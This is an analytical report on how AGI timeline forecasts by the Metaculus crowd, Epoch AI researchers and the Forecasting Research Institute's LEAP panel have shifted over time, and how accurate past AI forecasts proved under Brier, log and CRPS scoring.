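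The passage of time without AGI should also move the date later. The February 2025 distribution had 25% of its probability before 10 October 2026. If 10% fell in the eight months to the end of October 2025, then reaching the end of that period without AGI, with no other change in beliefs, would move the median to the old 55th percentile, a year to a year and a half later. The actual move was more than three years, so the passage of time would explain less than half of it.

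The series for weakly general AI shows more clearly how a forecast date can move later just because time passes. Its median was about two years away in March 2023, January 2025, October 2025 and June 2026. This does not prove that the forecasting was bad. A forecaster who thinks weakly general AI has a constant 29% chance of arriving each year will always have a median two years ahead, and would have put the chance of it not arriving between March 2023 and June 2026 at about one in three. The pattern ended in the second half of 2026, when the median came to within about a year.

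Changing a question's bounds can also move its median. Many older Metaculus questions had closed bounds, which forced even members who thought the event might never happen to put all their probability inside the permitted range. Opening the upper bound lets members put probability beyond it, which pushes the median later. On the AGI questions, the upper bound is around the year 2200, and only 1.7% of the general AI crowd's probability was beyond it in early 2025. Moving that much probability shifts the median by a few months at most, so the bounds explain very little of the change in these forecasts.

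Inconsistencies between questions are a better sign of how loosely the crowd holds these dates. At the end of October 2025, Metaculus members expected superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI by about 33 months. Their median date for weakly general AI was October 2027, which puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030, nearly three years before their median for general AI. A gap that large suggests that few members had compared the superintelligence and general AI questions. Some of it may have other causes, since medians don't add up exactly, a much smaller group answered the superintelligence question, and a superintelligence could in principle lack the robotics to build a model car. The member who predicted the swings of 2022 said in the crowd's defence that nearly all the forecasters are unpaid, and that checking thousands of questions against one another takes more time than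 most people have.

### Grading the AI forecasts

Three studies between 2021 and 2023 graded Metaculus's AI forecasts, though not the AGI dates themselves. They used different scores.

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$. Always answering 50% gets 0.25, and lower is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score as the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same 70% forecast scores $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$, and higher is better. Confident mistakes can lower a log score without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero, while a Brier score can't get worse than 1.

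#### July 2021: 64 resolved questions

The earliest study, by a volunteer researcher, used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date, the crowd's Brier score was 0.203. Its probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of so few happening would have been about 2.5%. But one slow year in AI affects many questions at once, so the result was less surprising than that.

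The crowd's forecasts on the 16 questions with numerical answers showed no consistent bias, as eight results showed faster or riskier progress than forecast and eight showed the opposite. But the forecasts were severely overconfident. About eight results should have fallen in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, and only two did.

The last seven questions were about dates, and six of them resolved earlier than the crowd's median forecast. This is mostly a selection effect, because the long-range questions that have already resolved are bound to be the early ones, so it is weak evidence that the crowd underestimates AI progress. The researcher therefore also looked at the five events that the crowd had given at least a 75% chance of happening by that point, and only two had happened.

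Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, called the study weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. The questions also covered very short periods, with a median of 77 days for the yes-or-no ones, which limits how far the results apply to a forecast for 2033. Some of the missing developments hadn't happened because nobody had tried. The same problem applies to the AGI questions, since an AI company has little reason to spend money on getting its best model through *Montezuma's Revenge*.

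#### May 2023: Metaculus grades itself

In March 2023 an outside analysis made the crowd look much worse. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, found an average Brier score of 0.230 on AI questions, against 0.151 on all questions, and described the AI forecasts as close to random. In the comments on Leong's post, Grilo added that the crowd's average score was 0.240 six months before an AI question resolved and 0.254 a year before, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The one-year figure is based on only 13 questions.

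Grilo also found that the more the crowd's forecast moved in the second half of a question's life, the worse its score tended to be. Commenters suggested that this is because hard questions produce both more surprises and more errors. That explanation is simpler and seems more likely than the other possibility, that members update badly.

Metaculus (2023) answered on 30 May with a study by three of its staff, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. They included every resolved AI question on the site, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numbers or dates, and averaged each forecast's score over the whole time the question was open. For the second group they used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. With the possible answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

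$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[o \le x]\right)^2 dx$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability the crowd gave to a result of $x$ or less, and $o$ is the actual result. In effect it turns the question into many yes-or-no questions ("Will the result be at most $x$?") and averages their Brier scores. The staff also graded the Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate that gave more weight to members with good records and pushed the combined forecast further towards certainty.

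| Lower is better | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Naive baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is 50% for every yes-or-no question and a flat distribution for everything else. Metaculus argued that 0.207 is a respectable score for hard questions. A simulated crowd with perfect calibration (its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and so on) still scored worse than 0.207 in almost a quarter of the runs.

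The defence rebuts the claim that the forecasts were "close to random", but its baselines are easy to beat. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.25 on yes-or-no questions, but fewer than half of such questions resolve yes. Grilo had calculated that giving every AI question the average rate, about 37%, would have scored 0.232. The crowd's 0.207 is 17% better than 0.25 but only 11% better than 0.232, although the second comparison is rough because the samples differ and nobody knew the average rate in advance. A flat distribution is also a weak baseline, since extending a trend line will usually beat it. One commenter welcomed the study but pointed out Metaculus's obvious conflict of interest and asked for the data and the analysis. Mühlbacher referred them to the site's public data interface and offered to share his code.

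The staff didn't test whether the crowd expected too much progress or too little. They also warned that a good record across AI questions, which cover topics such as company funding and export bans, doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question.

#### July 2023: a tournament with prizes

In 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI forecasting questions from Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly, and Javier Prieto graded the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. His version of the log score compares a forecast with a flat distribution, so a score of zero means the forecast did no better than the flat distribution.

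The average score was 0.701. With natural logarithms, this means that the forecasts typically gave the true answer about twice the probability that a flat distribution would have. The average over all of Metaculus's numerical and date questions was 2.17, or almost nine times the flat distribution's probability. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored better than the flat distribution. Prieto suggested that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that the prizes hadn't attracted enough careful work. An earlier, smaller series with top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.766 on its 11 resolved questions of this kind.

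A question about COCO, a test of how well AI locates objects in images, shows how a confident forecast can get a very poor log score. The forecast was for almost no change by June 2021, with the middle half of its probability between 57.32 and 57.61 points. After the question closed, a new paper raised the record. The result was 58.70, only 2% above the forecast's median, but the forecast scored −2.61.

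Across all the questions, forecasters showed no overall bias, because two opposite biases cancelled out. They underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain the difference. Prieto doubted that these results meant AI was advancing faster than its influence on the world, partly because the computing questions were largely about supercomputers that run scientific simulations rather than AI, and the paper counts may have depended on conference deadlines. Nearly all the forecasts had also come due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

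This helps to reconcile the tournament with the 2021 study, which leaned the other way. Whether forecasters look too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI depends on the mix of questions. The AGI criteria are mostly tests of ability, which suggests the crowd's AGI date would be too late, as its benchmark forecasts were. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and AI experts had also expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, and that superforecasters were further off.

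A few of the crowd's AGI forecasts can now be graded, and they weakly suggest that its dates were too early. In 2023, its median date for weakly general AI was January 2026, which passed with the question still open. In early 2025, it gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026, and that question was also still open when the date passed. Neither miss is strong evidence, because the crowd gave the first event only a 50% chance of happening by its date and the second only 25%. An existing system could already be good enough to pass the four tests for weakly general AI, the easier set, without anyone having tried it on all of them.

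### What Metaculus changed afterwards

The Metaculus staff said in their 2023 study that they planned more analyses of accuracy. *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus's more recent account of its record, covers the site as a whole and gives no separate score for AI. It reports that the community prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile of a large annual forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024, and that events the crowd rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. These results are good evidence about questions that resolve within a year, but the earlier studies found that AI questions were harder for the crowd than most.

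In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its old points with a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a naive guess, and a Peer score, which compares it with other members' forecasts. Metaculus credited the idea behind Peer scores to Samotsvety's Nuño Sempere. An older score had depended on the community prediction, so any change to the aggregation formula would have altered members' results. The new scores leave Metaculus freer to improve the formula.

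A year later Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction, the aggregate that had done better on yes-or-no AI questions in 2023 (0.182 against 0.207) but slightly worse on questions about numbers and dates. Mühlbacher had explained in the comments on the study that the crowd was already overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions, and that pushing forecasts further towards certainty made this worse. The AGI questions are about dates, so they probably lost little from the change.

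Who forecasts on the site has also changed. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes Metaculus's FutureEval project, in which AI systems are now nearly as accurate as the community prediction but still behind the site's professional forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the site's summer tournament. Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default, so the AGI date is still the forecast of its human members, though they may consult an AI.

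## Epoch AI: grading a year of forecasts and disagreeing in public

Epoch AI's record on timelines includes predictions by individual researchers, whose medians have differed by a factor of about three. Epoch has also twice judged sets of forecasts, which mostly came from other people. Unlike Metaculus, it has no official AGI date that readers can follow from year to year.

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that he started Epoch out of frustration, having found as a PhD student that hardly anyone was systematically studying the trends behind AI. Epoch's staff analyse those trends and project them forward. Much of their output is short. In 2025 they published 40 newsletter issues and 14 reports and papers, according to Epoch AI's impact report for that year.

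Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, carries a notice that posts give their authors' views and that Epoch as a whole doesn't necessarily endorse them. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, said on its podcast that staff had done internal forecasting exercises and that his dates were usually close to the earliest. Epoch's formal models don't represent a shared staff view either. In 2025 Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, said she disagreed with how GATE, Epoch's model of AI and the economy, treats investment.

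### The 2023 review of other people's forecasts

Epoch's closest thing to a collective opinion on timelines dates from January 2023. In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) compared ten forecasts, five from explicit models and five from people's judgment. Eight staff members weighted the forecasts in each group separately, according to how much they trusted each one.

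| Forecast | Average weight | Probability by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights still needed | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| **Models combined** | | 27% | 2089 |
| *Judgment* | | | |
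| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| **Judgment combined** | | 57% | 2045 |

The biological anchors model, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI from quantities in nature, such as what a human brain computes in a lifetime. It then estimates when someone could afford that much. Semi-informative priors, by Tom Davidson, is a more careful version of Laplace's law. The phase transitions model extrapolates from the time between past transformations of the economy.

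Wynroe and colleagues combined the models' forecasts by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, $P = \sum_i w_i P_i$. They treated each weight $w_i$ as the chance that a model's assumptions are right and $P_i$ as the forecast if they are. They combined the judgment-based forecasts with a weighted geometric mean of odds, because those forecasters had already taken everything they knew into account. Samotsvety used the same basic method.

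The combined model date depends heavily on who sets the weights. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. The first person's weights give about 41% when applied to the 2050 figures in the table, and the second person's give about 16%. The ten forecasts also overlap, since Cotra's personal timeline updates her own model and Karnofsky drew on several of the listed models.

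Epoch AI warned that the weights measure relative trust and needn't match its staff's all-things-considered timelines. So neither 2089 nor 2045 is an Epoch forecast, and later statements by its researchers aren't revisions of those dates.

### The 2025 survey

Epoch AI's most useful work on how well people forecast AI is *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (January 2026), which grades predictions that 421 people made in a survey around the start of 2025. Anson Ho wrote it in collaboration with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, the publication that ran the survey.

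AI Digest found most of the participants through its newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The results therefore come from a group that already expected very fast progress.

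The last column of the table shows the actual rise divided by the rise the median respondent predicted, so a figure above 1 means the quantity grew faster than expected.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
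| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

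Ho judged that the median respondent did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench. This was a little generous to the OSWorld forecast, because the best known score at the time was 66.3%, and the corrected result makes the miss almost 13 points. Earlier, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* had reported that by April, a third of the way through the year, AI had covered about half the distance to the median forecast.

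Respondents overestimated the score on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies work hard to raise this particular score, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Ho found these arguments sensible and was slightly puzzled by the result. The forecast left little room for error, since all the models Epoch had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted too high a score, as Lifland and Kokotajlo noted.

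On Cybench, some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. The second mistake was about companies' incentives, so it is weak evidence of how well respondents understood AI's abilities.

Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, and actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the previous year's total. Ho also considered whether respondents had confused annualized revenue with the year's total, but few of their written explanations showed signs of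 this.

Public concern, by contrast, rose much less than respondents expected. A few had forecast figures above 5%, expecting job losses and safety worries to alarm the public.

Another set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Respondents doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels and dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

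Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, an average of about 77% of the ranges contained it. That is good calibration, and far better than the Metaculus crowd's on numerical AI questions in the 2021 study. Calibration was worse on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges included the true figure.

#### Did respondents overreact to o3?

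OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, which made it possible to test whether respondents overreacted to the news. The best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

Ho called this slight over-updating, which seems right, but the later forecasts were still much closer to the result. Different people also responded before and after, so the gap doesn't only reflect people changing their minds. The 24% figure came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final score came from Epoch's, which tends to produce lower scores. Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so some of the apparent overreaction may come from the difference in testing.

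Ho's own forecast had been further off. In May 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable guess at the time. In the assessment, he blamed the miss on updating too much after o3 and relying too much on the benchmark's difficulty levels, which don't very cleanly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't. This is a small but proper self-assessment, because he published the forecast beforehand, admitted the miss and explained it.

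### What one year can say about AGI dates

The median survey respondent expected HLMI in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks. From this, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tentatively concluded that "naively" AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030.

The survey's own results weaken that inference. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later, but their predictions were slightly less accurate, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). The same naive argument would therefore support dates after 2030 just as well.

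People can also agree about next year's benchmarks and disagree by decades about AGI. Ho gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, whose disagreement is largely over how well benchmark scores indicate how close AGI is. RE-Bench consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many things happening at once. A model could therefore beat the human baseline on RE-Bench and still be a long way from automating AI research.

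Even the 2030 date is vague, because Ho and the AI Futures Project described HLMI differently. Ho described it as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical tasks. The AI Futures Project described it as covering only cognitive tasks. Physical tasks would require capable robots, so the two milestones could arrive years apart.

The organisers' results are only partly public, because the AI Futures Project named only staff who agreed to it. It reported that Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Those are good results, particularly for Kokotajlo, who answered before o3 and came eighth of the 138 people who did. Lifland, who decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, kept his ranking anonymous.

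The survey is more informative about particular arguments for a date. Revenue is the best example, since Erdil had based his much later timeline on it.

### Erdil's date moves earlier

Epoch's researchers have used a different milestone almost every time they have given a date. Where they gave a number of years instead, the table shows the equivalent calendar year.

| When | Who | Milestone | Forecast |
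|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median about 2063 |
| March 2025 | Erdil | AI could do any job that people could do remotely | Median about 2055 |
| March 2025 | Barnett | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years | Median 2035 to 2040 |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045 |
| September 2025 | Edelman, apparently | AI does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2035 |
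| September 2025 | Sevilla, apparently | The same | Modal year 2034 |

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Erdil's median was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. Sixteen months later, he publicly cut it to about 30 years in a recorded conversation, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025). He changed his estimate because of revenue. In 2023 he had thought the leading companies might make $30 billion to $100 billion a year within ten years, and by 2025 that looked likely by 2028 or 2029. He had also been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics, but he put little weight on that.

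Barnett then asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way". If every revision makes a forecast earlier, the next one is predictable, and the forecaster should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias. Years earlier, before he knew much about AI, he would have guessed 200 years until the economy grew by 30% a year. Barnett's own forecast had started in the late 21st century, and he suggested that they might have begun in different places and moved in the same way.

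A month later Erdil's median was about 20 years. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) doesn't mention the earlier figure or explain the difference. If anything, the new milestone sounds harder, because fully automating remote work takes longer than building an AI that could do it. At about the same time, Erdil left Epoch to start Mechanize with his colleague Tamay Besiroglu. The company aims to automate all work. Their interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast has a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades". A ten-year difference between statements made so close together suggests that Erdil was quite unsure of his median.

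#### The revenue argument

Erdil estimated how much AI would earn if it did all remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He multiplied this by four, because the country produces about a quarter of the world's output, then lowered it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. At a constant growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If it rose by the same dollar amount every quarter, as it roughly had since early 2023, it would take centuries.

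He expected something in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose seven doublings remain and the next takes one year. With no slowdown they take seven years in total. With Erdil's slowdown, each takes $1/0.7$ times as long as the one before, and the total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6} \left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^k \approx 26 \text{ years}$$

Erdil's conclusion depends on a sharp slowdown. He wrote that the exact figure of 30% isn't essential because any slowdown would give a date decades away, but in this example a 10% fall per doubling gives about ten years and a 20% fall gives about 15. His main precedent for a sharp slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

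Erdil also did not expect self-improving AI to offset the slowdown. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will first automate AI research and then improve itself very quickly. Erdil argued that researchers' work is messier than coding tests suggest, and that AI progress also depends on computing power for experiments and on real-world data. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade without much growth in computing power.

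#### What has happened since

Erdil did not explicitly list what would change his mind, but his reasons imply what would. He would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, and he saw no clear trend of improvement in what he called agency, the ability to carry out long plans and adapt them sensibly.

Revenue has so far grown faster than he expected. By the end of 2025, the three companies in the survey had a combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion, the bottom of the range he had expected after ten years, and they reached it in about two. One year of fast growth doesn't rule out the later slowdown that is central to his argument. But in March 2025 similar evidence led him to choose an earlier date, and this evidence points to an even earlier one.

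The results on agency are mixed. Erdil's example in March 2025 was the AI model Claude, which needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game. Cotra reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by June 2026 a newer Claude model had finished a whole Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But a July report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* found that leading models did not improve over 30 attempts at a board game and scored far below expert humans. That supports Erdil's view that AI still lacks ordinary abilities people take for granted.

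Neither Erdil nor Barnett, who has also left Epoch, seems to have published a new date since. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks Erdil, Besiroglu and other forecasters, reported in April 2026 that everyone who had revised their forecast since January had moved it earlier. It also reported that forecasts generally moved earlier between 2023 and 2025, and named Besiroglu as an exception.

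### Sevilla's estimates hold steady

Sevilla's published views are less precise than Erdil's but more consistent. In October 2024 he avoided naming a year and reasoned from the computing power needed to train an AI that could replace human scientists. The largest AI models then took about $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, which was evidently too few. Re-running human evolution might take $10^{40}$, which seemed like too many. He spread his probability roughly evenly across the powers of ten from $10^{26}$ to $10^{36}$, and told listeners not to take such numbers very seriously.

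In September 2025, Sevilla and Edelman discussed the years to 2040 on an episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*. Edelman appears to have given 2035 for all cognitive tasks, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla named 2034 as his modal year. He expected models in 2030 to use about $10^{29}$ operations and thought those of 2034 might use 100 times as many, or $10^{31}$, which is exactly the midpoint of his range from a year earlier. The two statements are therefore compatible, and naming a year this time doesn't show that he had changed his mind. Both said they had put little work into their numbers.

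One of their nearer-term predictions now looks cautious. Sevilla expected AI to solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, with some human guidance. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. In April 2026 Epoch also reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch didn't give a new AGI date with that finding.

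### The forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Entries closed on 25 January, and the final results won't be available until the end of the year.

Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has already graded some of her separate predictions. In January 2026 she named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, such as video and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by December and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence counted two clear successes, a third that was probable and a fourth that AI had achieved "in spirit". Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

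The count alone is weaker evidence than that. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by December, or three by mid-August at an even pace. Two successes by mid-August would be slightly behind that pace, and four would be slightly ahead. Her clearest underestimates were in mathematics and in METR's time horizon, where her forecast already looked too low by early March. She declined to automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

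Epoch's researchers have looked for better evidence than benchmarks about when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that building ever more complex benchmarks is a fundamentally flawed way to find out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November Kelly Hong tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

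## The Forecasting Research Institute: the same question asked nine months apart

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey designed to put the same questions to the same people more than once. This makes changes in their forecasts easier to track than those of Epoch's researchers, who rarely gave two dates for the same milestone, or the Metaculus crowd, whose members partly changed between readings. LEAP repeated a question for the first time in spring 2026, about nine months after first asking it.

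The wording has to stay the same because it can change answers enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique of LEAP, cites an earlier institute survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning.

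Whether the same people answer each time also matters. Large surveys of AI researchers published in 2018 and 2023 gave median dates of 2061 and 2047 for human-level AI, but each survey recruited its own sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Before LEAP, few studies had gone back to the same respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted researchers who had answered an earlier one and found no real change in their forecasts for human-level AI.

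### The 2022 tournament

LEAP grew out of the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts in 2022 and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters expected AGI late. Their median date was 2060 under one definition, and they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under another. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

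By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
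| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They may have underestimated AI partly because they expected its inputs to grow slowly. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the superforecasters expected spending on training to rise by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's default range was 34% to 91%.

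The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. People who did well on the short-range questions didn't share a particular view about long-range risks, so the scores are little help in deciding whose AGI date to trust.

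The institute changed its methods after the tournament, though mostly for other reasons. LEAP's panelists must answer all or nearly all the questions in a survey, and they work alone because debate in the tournament had rarely settled disagreements. Neither change corrects a tendency to underestimate AI. The institute published the scoring in September 2025, three months after the panel started, so the scoring could not have shaped LEAP's original design.

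### Who sits on the panel and how it works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and its first three monthly surveys, or waves. In those waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

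Each wave has five or six questions. On most numerical questions, panelists give the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, then explain their reasons. Experts receive about $167 a survey, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90.

The institute normally reports the median of each group's answers. Where the answers are probabilities that must add up to 100%, it reports averages. It also separates two kinds of spread. If $X$ is an outcome and $i$ is an expert picked at random, then

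$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid i)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid i])$$

The first term on the right is how unsure the average expert is, and the second is how much the experts disagree. Each accounted for about half of the total in the first three waves. A group's combined forecast can therefore narrow because its members have become surer or because their forecasts have moved closer together, and researchers can use panel data to distinguish the two.

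Only about 7% of the experts on the institute's recruitment lists took part. Participants were twice as likely as the experts invited to have ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%) and less than half as likely to work at a leading AI lab (8% against 18%). Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, but as with Samotsvety, a lasting bias distorts the level of the forecasts more than the change from one year to the next.

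One early question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The experts' average for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the expected share of panelists isn't the probability of rapid progress. A panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the others to call it rapid. The institute then changed the wording in its report.

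### What changed in nine months

The repeated question was about AI's impact on society by the end of 2040. Panelists divided their probability among levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The levels used here run from 5 (a successful product, such as a leading brand of windshield wiper) to 10 (an event on the scale of the rise of humans). Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

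The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Of these people, 264 were experts or superforecasters.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
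| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The table covers only experts who answered both times, so new arrivals and dropouts can't have produced these changes. The experts who stayed also seem to have been typical of the panel. The summer 2025 probabilities for all experts imply an average of roughly 7.7 to 7.9, close to the 7.86 of those who came back. The passage of time doesn't explain the rise either, since AI had nine months less to reach a high level by 2040.

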